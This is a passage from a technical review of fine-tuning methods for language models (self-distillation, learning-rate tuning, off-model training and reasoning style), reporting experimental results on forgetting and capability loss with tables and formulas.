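Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation in which one bell curve stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT on samples from the target moved probability away from the old curve, while training on the model's own samples mostly moved the new curve. When the model had only one curve to represent both, SFT caused slightly less forgetting. The advantage of fresh samples depends on whether the model can change its behaviour on the new task separately from the rest. The advantage also shrank when the new task was farther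 from the model's starting point.

### On-policy SDFT

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the reference answers instead. On-policy SDFT has two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student answers the prompt x without the reference. The teacher's prompt contains both x and the reference answer y, followed by a request for "a response of your own, including the thinking process". The teacher doesn't write a response. It computes a probability for every possible next token at each point in the student's answer, ŷ, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

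L = average over ŷ ~ P(· | x) of Σₜ KL(P_T(· | x, y, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁))

Here P_T is the teacher and P is the student. The paper's stated objective has the two distributions in the opposite order, but Shenfeld and colleagues used this order in their experiments because it worked better.

Suppose the student answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "The answer is 5". A teacher with the right answer in its prompt would probably assign probabilities similar to the student's for the first three words and then strongly favor "4", so almost all of the correction would apply to the error. A rewritten dataset would instead contain a full answer such as "The answer is 4" and train the student to produce every word of it. The dataset also gives only one correct token at each position, whereas the teacher can leave some probability on acceptable alternatives. Training with the teacher also uses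 the student's own text, so the student learns how to continue after its own mistakes.

The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly. After each update, the new teacher weights are:

teacher ← (1 − α) × teacher + α × student

With α = 0.01, the teacher moves one hundredth of the way towards the student. A frozen teacher gave weaker results because it did not improve as the student learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable, since small random changes could reinforce themselves.

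Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 per cent of the tool-use problems. With a reference answer in its prompt, it solved all of them. Having the answer made this easy, but Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of the responses and judged all the reasoning valid. The model prompted this way, which served as the teacher, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

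Each cell below gives the score on the new task, then the average on six tests of earlier abilities.

| Training | Science | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then restoration | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| On-policy SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

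The restoration method comes from Thinking Machines. After SFT, the fine-tuned model answers general prompts, and the original model grades each token of its answers. This recovered much of what SFT had damaged, but on-policy SDFT learned more and preserved more on all three tasks.

In an experiment similar to rewriting SDFT, Shenfeld and colleagues had the teacher write tool-use answers in advance and trained the student on this fixed set. The student performed better than with SFT on the original answers but worse than with on-policy SDFT, so fresh sampling adds a benefit that a good teacher's fixed answers don't provide. The comparison covered only performance on tool use, so it doesn't show how well the fixed answers would have prevented forgetting.

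Sometimes the benefit has more to do with length than with wording. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT cut its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. On-policy SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens. Training on the terse answers had taught the model to reason less, and SDFT avoided this by never training on their text.

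On-policy SDFT also passes on some of the teacher's habits. Students sometimes began with phrases such as "Based on the text…" when their prompt contained no text. Excluding the first few tokens from the loss mostly fixed this. The method also had trouble turning a model that did not reason step by step into one that did, which is a serious limitation if the developer wants to change how the model writes. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to make good use of the reference. It did better than SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. Training took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT.

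### Keeping the reference text and softening its targets

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the idea of a teacher that has the reference in its prompt but drop the fresh sampling. In their method, gold-conditioned distillation, the teacher's prompt contains the reference answer and an instruction to repeat it. The student and teacher then both process the reference text, and training matches their predictions at each of its n tokens:

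L = (1/n) Σₜ KL(P_T(· | x, y, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Neither copy generates text during training. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, whereas SFT pushes the probability of the reference token toward 1.

In the earlier arithmetic example, suppose the reference is "four" and the teacher gives "four" 0.60 and "4" 0.35. The upward push on "four" falls from 0.98 to 0.58, and the downward push on "4" falls from 0.90 to 0.55. The model still learns the unfamiliar word, but training pushes it away from its usual one less strongly.

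The teacher's uncertainty seems to be mainly about wording. Zhu and colleagues examined positions in about 200 tool-use prompts where the teacher gave the reference token a probability of at most 0.85. Its alternatives included "mass" for "weight" and "influenced" for "impacted". At these positions, the reference token had an average probability of 0.10 in the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, 0.94 after SFT and 0.86 after gold-conditioned distillation. The combined probability of the untrained model's five most likely tokens fell from 0.88 to 0.05 after SFT and to 0.10 with the softer targets from distillation. Distillation therefore preserved twice as much of the student's original phrasing as SFT did, but still only a small part of it.

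The table gives the tool-use results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the average on five general tests.

| Training | Tool use | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| SFT | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| On-policy SDFT | 35.1 | 66.0 |
| Gold-conditioned distillation | 67.0 | 64.8 |

The advantage over SFT in this run is only one of the tool-use test's 97 questions, though the average over five runs was also higher (66.9 against 66.0). The gains were larger for Qwen2.5-3B (66.7 against 61.1 over five runs) and Qwen3-4B-Base (69.6 against 63.2). Softer targets helped these models learn from unfamiliar text but did little to reduce forgetting. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 59.7 on the general tests with either method, down from 64.4.

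On-policy SDFT left Llama worse at tool use than before training across repeated runs. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who used Qwen and Olmo models. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA and reported searching for better SDFT learning rates only on their news task, so their training settings may partly explain the decline.

The news task has 400 questions about events after the models' training data ended. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, paraphrased every question and answer. The students trained on the paraphrases and were tested on the original questions, so they could not succeed by memorising wording. Each cell gives accuracy on the news questions, then the average on the general tests.

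| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 / 64.4 | 1.0 / 62.0 | 0.3 / 66.0 |
| SFT | 36.8 / 57.4 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 48.3 / 60.5 |
| On-policy SDFT | 10.3 / 59.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 5.8 / 65.1 |
| Gold-conditioned distillation | 38.0 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 54.4 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

On-policy SDFT forgot the least but also learned very little. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students' early answers were mostly wrong, so the teacher was giving guidance on poor text. For instance, if a student replies that it has no information about an event, the reply may have no place for the missing name.

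Shenfeld and colleagues got a very different result when they taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters from 2025. On-policy SDFT reached 89 per cent accuracy, against 80 for SFT, and 98 against 80 on questions that used the new facts indirectly. Their teacher had the Wikipedia article as well as the answer, and accuracy fell to 75 per cent when the teacher had only the article. The dataset also contained many questions about each event. On-policy training can evidently teach new facts, but it seems to need a stronger model or more help than the news task provided.

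The direction of the KL divergence also matters for new facts. When Zhu and colleagues reversed it in their own method, accuracy on the news questions fell from 38.0 to 11.0 per cent. In the earlier example of Mara Velden's birthplace, suppose the student gives "Dunmore" a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.90, with the remainder spread evenly. The loss above pushes "Dunmore" up by 0.90, but the reversed loss pushes it up by only about 0.009 because it weights each token by the student's own probability. This weighting avoids disturbing the student's habits, but it also makes the student slow to learn a name it would almost never produce.

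Keeping the model close to the original also did not help it learn the news. Zhu and colleagues ran ordinary SFT with an added penalty for KL divergence from the original model. A weak penalty made almost no difference, and stronger ones substantially reduced accuracy on the news questions.

### Lower learning rates and smaller batches

All these methods look better if ordinary SFT forgets badly. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of this forgetting comes from the training settings. They varied the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each update.

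On Qwen2.5-7B and the same tool-use data, a learning rate of 0.00005 with batches of 64 gave a score of 67.4 on the new task and 54.3 on the six tests of earlier abilities. A learning rate of 0.00001 with batches of 16 gave 66.3 and 63.5. The second setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question out of 97, and 9.27 points higher on the earlier abilities. The untrained model had scored 65.0 on the earlier abilities. On-policy SDFT scored 67.4 on the new task and 64.4 on the earlier abilities.

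Joshi and colleagues also reran SFT on Chen and colleagues' data. Each cell gives the change on the trained task, followed by the average change on other tasks.

| Model and trained task | SFT, higher rate | SFT, lower rate | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
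| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Both SFT columns use the same training answers. The lower-rate runs used a learning rate five to ten times smaller and batches four to eight times smaller. When MMLU was the trained task, these changes improved performance on it as well as preserving performance on the other tasks.

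The learning rate used in the original experiments is uncertain. *Retaining by Doing* gives 0.000005 for its larger models, but Joshi and colleagues took 0.00005 from the training script released with the paper. Their run at the higher rate lost 33.0 points after MMLU training, close to the 38.5 that Chen and colleagues reported, so the original experiments probably used the script's rate.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate themselves. It reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the trained task even after ten passes through the data. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. They used batches of 128 for MMLU and IFEval. With 12,000 MMLU examples, two passes give about 190 updates at that batch size and 1,500 at a batch size of 16. Many small steps seem to teach the task with less damage than a few large ones. But on science questions,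 a third pass at a low rate did not match the best result from two passes at a higher rate.

### Choosing settings for both goals

A developer usually keeps the settings that give the best validation score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues add the change in earlier abilities and maximise the sum:

U = (new-task score after training − before) + (earlier-ability score after training − before)

Joshi and colleagues measured earlier abilities with nine categories of test, including mathematics, programming and safety. When the new task was science questions, choosing SFT settings by that task alone gave a gain of 36.8 points and a loss of 8.5, so U was 28.3. Maximising U gave a gain of 34.6 and a loss of 1.4, which raised U to 33.2. U weights gain and loss equally, but a developer who cares more about safety than about one extra point on science questions could weight them differently. Joshi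 and colleagues also tested a rule that picks the largest gain within a maximum acceptable loss.

The table below compares SFT and on-policy SDFT on Qwen2.5-7B, with settings chosen by U. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the loss of earlier abilities.

| Task | SFT | On-policy SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

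The two methods are about equal on science and tool use, although the tool-use settings were chosen on the same 97 questions used for the final scores. On-policy SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam, where SFT lowered the MATH score by about 19 points and on-policy SDFT lowered it by about 2. If the developer accepts a loss of at most three points, on-policy SDFT gains 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT gains only 7.3. The theoretical paper *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) likewise finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT in learning a single task.

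Joshi and colleagues grant that on-policy SDFT is more robust: it tolerates a wider range of learning rates before forgetting becomes severe, and it generally loses less when the rate is too high. But its settings also need careful selection. On the bar exam, choosing them by the new task alone gained 0.1 points and lost 3.1 points of earlier ability. Results with a 14-billion-parameter model were similar.

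Tuning may not close the gap on every task. *RL's Razor* had also compared the best trade-offs from dozens of runs, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batch sizes from 16 to 128, and SFT still forgot more than reinforcement learning. The gap was largest in mathematics, where the training answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and even small gains came with large losses. Joshi and colleagues didn't test that dataset. DeepSeek-R1's long solutions probably differ greatly from those of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in reasoning and length as well as style.

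### What a lower learning rate implies about style

Joshi and colleagues did not train any model on rewritten answers, so they did not directly test self-rewriting. Their result still shows that unfamiliar style alone is not enough to cause severe forgetting. Llama 3.1 8B lost 33 points in one run and none in another, although both runs used the same answers in the same unfamiliar wording.

A lower learning rate could still contribute, because in a simple training step the learning rate multiplies the push on each token. At a tenth of the learning rate, the push of 0.98 on "four" has about the same effect as a push of 0.098 at the full rate, which is close to the 0.10 for the familiar answer "4". A lower rate therefore weakens the effect of strange wording, but it weakens the correction of errors and the learning of new facts just as much. Rewriting is meant to reduce only the pushes that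 come from wording. In principle, that would let a developer keep a higher learning rate for content the model needs to learn.

The size of the weight change does not seem to fully explain forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of weight change during training and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. This agrees with the weak relationship between weight change and forgetting in the image classifier.

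At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require the model to write a response, such as programming and mathematics, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options. The model may have kept much of its knowledge but lost the habits it needs to write a usable answer, which would be partly a matter of style. The larger drop could also come from reasoning errors, since writing a long solution gives the model more chances to make them, and these tests can't separate the two explanations.

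Yang and colleagues show the benefit of rewriting at only one setting. To find out whether it persists after tuning, a developer would train on original and rewritten answers across the same range of learning rates and batch sizes, then compare the two at their best settings, chosen by U. If the advantage disappeared, rewriting would mainly protect against a learning rate that is too high. The bar exam would be a good benchmark for this comparison, because even well-tuned SFT lost almost ten points on it.

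## Why training on another model's chat answers lowers mathematics scores

Joshi and colleagues found that a high learning rate lowers scores far more on tests that require a written response than on tests that compare fixed options. Researchers reported a similar pattern in a May 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum. They fine-tuned models on other models' replies to ordinary chat prompts, and some of the fine-tuned models became much worse at mathematics. The researchers concluded that the training had pushed the models into an unfamiliar way of reasoning.

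### Which scores fell

In each run, the researchers used LoRA to train a student model on a teacher model's answers to prompts from Alpaca. The models included several from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and some teachers were leading commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four tests: IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 (a selection from MATH) and a set of Olympiad problems.

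The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. On MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems, scores fell sharply for some pairs of models and much less for others. With 200 problems, a score has a standard error of about three points, so only the large drops are good evidence of a real decline.

In this study, an MMLU answer is a single token, whereas a competition problem usually takes a long chain of reasoning. The researchers therefore suspected that the damage grows with the amount of reasoning a problem needs, and the results at different difficulty levels of MATH-500 supported this. Removing Alpaca's simple mathematics prompts, which could have taught the students bad methods directly, made no difference.

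### A weak teacher

A student trained to imitate a weaker model might also imitate its lower ability. Chat replies contain little mathematics, but they may still reveal how capable their writer is, and a student will predict a weaker model's replies better if it answers like a less capable model. This could explain why replies by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, lowered scores so much. It doesn't explain why replies by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also lowered the scores of Qwen students, which are weaker than either teacher.

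The researchers also fitted a line relating each student's drop in score to the gap in performance between teacher and student. If scores fell only because students imitated weaker teachers, the line should predict no drop when the two are equally good. It predicted a substantial drop there, and reached zero only at a gap of −0.13, which presumably means a teacher 13 points better than the student.

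The gap may still matter somewhat. Most of the fit came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and tend to damage other models when used as teachers. Without them, the correlation was 0.389, so the gap accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation.

### Surprising text

Ren and colleagues' familiarity hypothesis suggests another cause, which is that the replies have high perplexity for the student model, meaning that it assigns them low probability. If this were the main cause, the replies with the highest perplexity should have done the most damage, but the LessWrong researchers found only a weak correlation between perplexity and damage.

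They also trained students on lists of numbers, which are hard to predict but contain no reasoning. Each prompt gave three numbers and asked for up to ten more three-digit numbers, separated by commas and without explanation. The task comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of the model that wrote its data even though the data contain no reference to that trait. The number lists had higher perplexity than the chat replies but lowered the students' scores much less.

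This is good evidence that high perplexity is not enough to cause the drop in mathematics scores. But number lists are an unusual kind of high-perplexity data. Suppose the student assigns equal probability to all ten digits at each position, and the teacher produces them equally often. Each digit then has a loss of 2.30, or a perplexity of 10. A training step pushes the digit in the data up by 0.90 and each of the others down by 0.10. Each digit appears a tenth of the time, so these pushes cancel out over many examples.

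Now suppose the teacher opens every chat reply with "Here", to which the student gives a probability of 0.30. The loss is 1.20 and the perplexity only 3.3, but every example pushes "Here" up, at first by 0.70. The less surprising text changes the student more. In general, a student's average loss on a teacher's text has two parts:

average loss = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ student)

Perplexity combines the entropy of the teacher's own choices, which training cannot remove, with the divergence between the teacher and the model being trained. Number lists have high entropy but probably low divergence, so the experiment counts against perplexity as the cause of the lower mathematics scores but not against divergence, which *RL's Razor* links to forgetting.

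Diao and colleagues would probably predict the same result, because when the student has no confident prediction of the next digit, the data has none to contradict.

Other experiments show a closer link between perplexity and damage. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on solutions to Python tasks by several different models, solutions with higher perplexity tended to cause larger drops in performance on other tasks. When de la Fuente and Conmy compared rewriters, the student scored lower on the science test GPQA after training on rewrites on which it had a higher average loss. It scored about 73 per cent before training, 67 to 69 after training on its own rewrites or those of the larger Qwen model, and 57 to 60 after training on those of GPT-4.1 or Sonnet-5. De la Fuente and Conmy caution that the rewriters differ in more than their distance from the student, so the comparison can't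 isolate the effect of perplexity.

De la Fuente and Conmy masked surprising tokens, leaving them out of the loss, as Wu and colleagues had done. Training Qwen3-32B on reasoning and answers by Claude Opus cut its GPQA score from about 70 per cent to 48. Masking the most surprising 5 per cent of tokens raised the score to 63. Masking helped less when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, raising the score from 51 to 57. These results are compatible with a stylistic cause, because wording unlike the model's own usually contains surprising tokens.

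### Noise in the weights

Training on ill-fitting replies might also change the weights more or less at random, which should make a student worse at everything, whatever the prompt. To test this, the LessWrong researchers trained each student on an equal mix of its own earlier replies, labeled "mode A", and the teacher's replies, labeled "mode B". They then ran the tests with one label or the other in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

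Scores fell in mode B but not in mode A. Random damage to the weights can't explain the difference, because both modes use the same weights. When the researchers trained all the weights, the result was much the same for two Qwen students, but Llama 3.3 70B got worse in both modes. The researchers suggest that replies by the 70B and 8B Llama models may be too alike for the student to keep the modes apart, but it is unclear why this would matter only when all the weights are trained.

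The experiment shows that the students learned something tied to a context, but not what they learned. A student could have picked up the teacher's phrasing, brevity or carelessness in mode B and kept its own habits in mode A.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The researchers use "reasoning style" to mean a model's habits when it works on a problem, including its phrases, the order and kind of its steps, how it divides the problem up, and how it checks its work. For example, Qwen models write their mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and often use it even in chat replies. They stopped using it after training on replies by Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely uses it in chat. The proposed explanation for the lower scores is that reinforcement learning had taught each student to solve problems only in its own style, so it reasons poorly in another model's.

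This definition covers both style, such as LaTeX formatting, and substance, such as checking a result. A student that stops checking its results has changed its reasoning, so the hypothesis could be true even if unfamiliar wording did no harm.

The researchers offer five pieces of evidence and consider each weak on its own. The number lists are one of the five, because a list of digits has little reasoning style for a student model to copy.

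### Restoring the old manner

The researchers regard recovery as the strongest evidence. After training students on replies by Llama 3.1 8B, they briefly trained them on chat replies the students had written before any of this training. These replies were unrelated to the mathematics tests, but training on them usually restored most of the lost performance quickly. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that for Qwen3-30B the benefit seemed to peak after only 320 replies.

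De la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 general chat examples into the Claude-written training data for Qwen3-32B. The model scored 71.7 per cent on GPQA when these examples contained its own reasoning and replies, and 38.9 per cent when they contained Sonnet's replies to the same prompts. The recovery therefore depended on which model wrote the replies, though this was a single run that tested only one other model.

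A few hundred chat replies can't teach a model Olympiad mathematics, so the ability must still have been there. Another experiment gives weaker evidence of this. The researchers let Qwen3-30B try each Olympiad problem up to 64 times, before and after training on Llama's replies, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The gap between the two versions narrowed as the number of attempts grew, but it didn't close. A gap tends to narrow anyway when both scores approach the maximum. Reinforcement learning on Olympiad problems also restored performance often, but not consistently.

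Quick recovery shows that the training suppressed an ability, but it doesn't show that style was the cause. Scores could also recover quickly if Llama's replies had taught a Qwen student to answer briefly. The student would skip steps on hard problems and get them wrong, and training on a few hundred of its own longer replies would restore both the length and the score. The same would be true if the student had stopped checking its work. Shenfeld and colleagues saw something similar when training on terse medical answers shortened a reasoning model's responses and lowered its accuracy.

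Some of the lost score may come from missing answers rather than worse reasoning. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained all of Qwen3-32B's weights on the Claude-written data, the share of GPQA questions on which it gave a readable final answer fell from about 98 per cent to 71 per cent. Allowing longer responses didn't help. Mixing in Qwen's own replies raised the share to 96 per cent and the score from 50.5 to 65.2. But the fine-tuned model was also less accurate than the original on the questions it did finish, so missing answers explain only part of the loss.

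When all the weights were trained, the Qwen students regained all their performance, but Llama 3.3 70B recovered only partly. Either its ability had been damaged, or its own old replies were too similar to the 8B model's to restore its original behavior.

The second piece of evidence comes from prefilling, which means writing the start of a response and having the model continue it. The researchers took Qwen students that had trained on Llama's replies and started their answers with text the students had written before that training. Scores rose as the openings grew longer. An opening may also contain part of the solution, so the researchers gave the same openings to Llama models, whose scores rose much more slowly. This makes it less likely that the students improved only because the openings contained part of the solution. But a Qwen student is better at mathematics than a small Llama model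 and may make better use of the same partial solution, whatever its style.

### Leaving the reasoning out of training

Some Qwen3 models can either write separate reasoning before the final answer or answer directly. The researchers trained two of them, Qwen3-8B and an older version of Qwen3-30B, on another model's replies with reasoning switched off, then tested them with reasoning switched on. Their mathematics scores fell less than in ordinary off-model training. The hypothesis predicts this, because the models solve the problem in their reasoning, which they were never trained to write like the teacher.

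However, the switch also works like the mode labels. The students learned the teacher's manner in one setting and took the tests in the other, so they could have confined any habit to the first setting, whether or not it concerned reasoning.

Training only on final answers doesn't always protect reasoning, either. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that included explanations but no separate reasoning. The models quickly became less likely to reason before answering. In several settings, the responses that still contained reasoning stayed accurate, so the models reasoned less often but no worse. The problem shrank greatly when the loss excluded the part of the text where reasoning was missing. The protection that the LessWrong researchers saw may therefore depend on the switch, which signaled when there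 would be no reasoning.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted trait during training and leaving the request out afterwards. The request already makes the trait likely, so training does less to make it a general habit. In one example from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training responses were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brief responses, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer.

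The LessWrong researchers tried to inoculate students against Llama 3.1 8B's style. They placed ten Alpaca prompts with Llama's replies before each training prompt, either in the system prompt or as earlier turns of a conversation, and removed them for the tests. This somewhat reduced the drop in mathematics scores for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but did less for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-4B. Ten examples may not bring out Llama's style equally well in every student, which could explain the difference. In the toy experiment, requests inoculated better when they brought out the trait more strongly before training.

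The researchers also ran a control in which the system prompt contained ten replies by Qwen3-30B, and these replies never prevented the loss. This control was needed because *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so the model shows less of what it learned when the prompt is absent, even without inoculation. Since Qwen's replies gave no protection, the benefit must have come from something specific to Llama's.

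The effect of Llama's replies may not come from their style. Ten replies by Llama also show how long its answers are, how many steps it writes out and how careful it is. They also make its next reply easier to predict, which lowers the loss and shrinks each update. Qwen's replies wouldn't make Llama's next reply easier to predict in this way, so the control can't separate the effect of inoculating against Llama's style from the effect of making the training text less surprising.

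Inoculation doesn't stop a model from learning the trait. Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that test prompts similar to the training prompt could easily bring the trait back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that do this most strongly put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. A student inoculated against Llama's style might therefore still lose accuracy when a prompt contains text that resembles Llama's.

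### Talking like a pirate

One control changed the students' style without using another model. The researchers told each student in the system prompt to talk like a pirate, then trained it on its replies with a normal system prompt. These replies were off-policy, although the student had written them itself. Training on them lowered scores little or not at all, except on IFEval, where talking like a pirate can itself break an instruction.

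The students could still do mathematics after training on pirate-style replies, which is hard to explain if unfamiliar wording lowers the scores. A student rarely says "Arr, matey" under a normal prompt, so the replies should have been both surprising and foreign in tone. A broader explanation based on reasoning style fits the result better, because the steps, the level of detail and the checks were presumably still the student's own. Those features belong at least partly to substance.

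Pirate speech is only one style, however, and the student could already adopt it on request. Llama's habits may be harder for a Qwen student to combine with its own way of solving problems. The pirate replies also contained only what the student already knew.

### The missing rewrite

These experiments don't test what happens when the student restates Llama's replies in its own words and trains on the restatements, keeping every claim, step and omission and about the same length. If foreign phrasing causes the loss, the mathematics scores should stay intact, but if the loss comes from short answers or missing checks, the restatements should do as much harm as the originals. The reverse experiment would have Llama reword the student's own replies without changing their content.

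The LessWrong researchers suggest that future work try paraphrasing the teacher's replies. Their follow-up tested several other remedies but not this one. Two other experiments are similar to the proposed one, and neither supports a simple explanation based on wording.

De la Fuente and Conmy compared training a student on its own rewrites with training it on GPT-4.1's. The student's own rewrites lowered its GPQA score less, whichever of the two models had written the first version. In the animal-welfare runs, where they also tested other abilities, they found no clear difference on MMLU, and both sets of rewrites lowered MATH scores by a similar amount. Using the student's own words therefore helped in science but not in mathematics, where the LessWrong students had lost so much.

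The other comes from *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* by Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on programming problems with a stronger teacher, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They varied which model wrote each part of the training text. In one version, the student wrote its own reasoning and final answer with the teacher's answer as a reference, much as in rewriting SDFT. In two other versions, one model wrote the reasoning and the other wrote the final answer.

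In their own method, TESSY, the two models take turns writing the reasoning. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the steps that solve the problem. Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the text off where it changes from one kind to the other. The student then writes the final answer.

| Training text | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME | OlympiadBench | GPQA |
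|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 18.8 | 72.9 | 69.8 | 60.2 |
| All by the teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 | 71.7 | 67.8 | 55.8 |
| Student's rewrite | 19.3 | 14.2 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 60.6 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 24.4 | 12.5 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 54.3 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 21.4 | 14.0 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 60.4 |
| TESSY | 36.7 | 25.4 | 75.3 | 69.8 | 59.3 |

LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench test programming. The AIME column averages two mathematics competitions of 30 problems each, so its smaller differences mean little.

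As in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, training on the student's own rewrites preserved its score in science (GPQA) but not in mathematics (AIME). Its AIME score fell by almost six points, compared with about one point after training on the teacher's text. Huang and colleagues say that rewriting a reference can teach a reasoning model to take shortcuts. A student that already has the answer doesn't need to search for it, so rewriting may have removed the exploration and checking that hard problems require, along with the teacher's style.

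The fourth row doesn't fit the reasoning-style hypothesis well. Training on the teacher's reasoning left the mathematics scores unchanged when the student wrote the final answers. The GPQA score fell by almost six points, though, so the harm from training on another model's reasoning seems to depend on the test.

TESSY provides the best evidence that style is a cause, since the student improved at programming even though the teacher wrote about 78 per cent of the tokens. But connecting phrases alone explain little of the improvement. When the teacher also wrote the final answers, the LiveCodeBench-Pro score was 12.3 points lower, only 2.3 points above the score from training on text written entirely by the teacher.

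TESSY's responses were also about 7,600 tokens shorter on average than the teacher's. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per response, TESSY solved more OJBench problems than the teacher alone. The method therefore changes the length and quality of the reasoning as well as its phrasing.

Huang and colleagues also showed the teacher an example of the student Qwen3-8B's responses and asked it to write in the same style. The final answers looked very similar to the student's, but scores still fell severely after training on this data. They suggest that the prompt had little control over the long reasoning before the answer. A content-preserving rewrite would have to cover that reasoning too, and someone would have to confirm that it kept each step and each check.

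## A classifier in which style alone causes wrong answers

Experiments on language models rarely isolate style, because a rewrite changes length, detail and reasoning along with wording. Liang and colleagues isolate it in an unrealistically simple classifier, where every answer is a single token. The tokens fall into groups of exact synonyms, so swapping one synonym for another changes only the wording. Liang and colleagues prove that training on a teacher that is always right can still cause wrong answers, solely because the teacher uses some synonyms more often than others.

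### Two answers with several wordings each

In this example, a classifier judges whether statements are true. It can reply "yes" or "correct" to a true statement and "no" or "incorrect" to a false one. These labels are invented, since the paper's tokens are abstract. In general, there are two classes of answer, 1 and 0, each with M ≥ 2 wordings.

A prompt is a list of numbers, the vector x. The right answer is class 1 if u · x is positive and class 0 otherwise, where u is a unit vector shared by all tasks. Tasks differ in which wordings the teacher prefers and in their typical prompts, which follow a bell curve around a task mean, μ. Liang and colleagues require μ to be perpendicular to u, so μ represents something that a task's prompts have in common but that doesn't affect the right answer, such as their topic.

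The classifier has a vector of weights, w, for each wording. The score of wording a is w_a · x, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(a | x) = exp(w_a · x) / Σ exp(w_c · x), summed over all 2M wordings c

This is a linear-softmax policy. Its reply is the single wording with the highest score.

Liang and colleagues split the weights into two parts. The semantic part of a class, α₁ or α₀, is the average of its wordings' weights. The style part of a wording, β_a, is the difference between its own weights and that average, so the style parts in each class sum to zero. The classifier answers with class 1 when

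(α₁ − α₀) · x + (largest β_a · x in class 1) − (largest β_a · x in class 0) > 0

The first term compares the meanings. The other two reflect only preferences among synonyms, but they can outweigh the first.

### The three theorems

The theorems compare SFT with reinforcement learning that rewards any wording of the right class. The reinforcement learning is exact, meaning it averages over all possible replies to a prompt instead of sampling a few. Some results concern a population step, an update averaged over all of a task's prompts rather than a sample of them.

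Theorem 1 concerns meaning. Let η be the step size and P_right the total probability of the right class. For any weights and any prompt, an SFT step changes α₁ − α₀ by

± (2η/M)(1 − P_right) x

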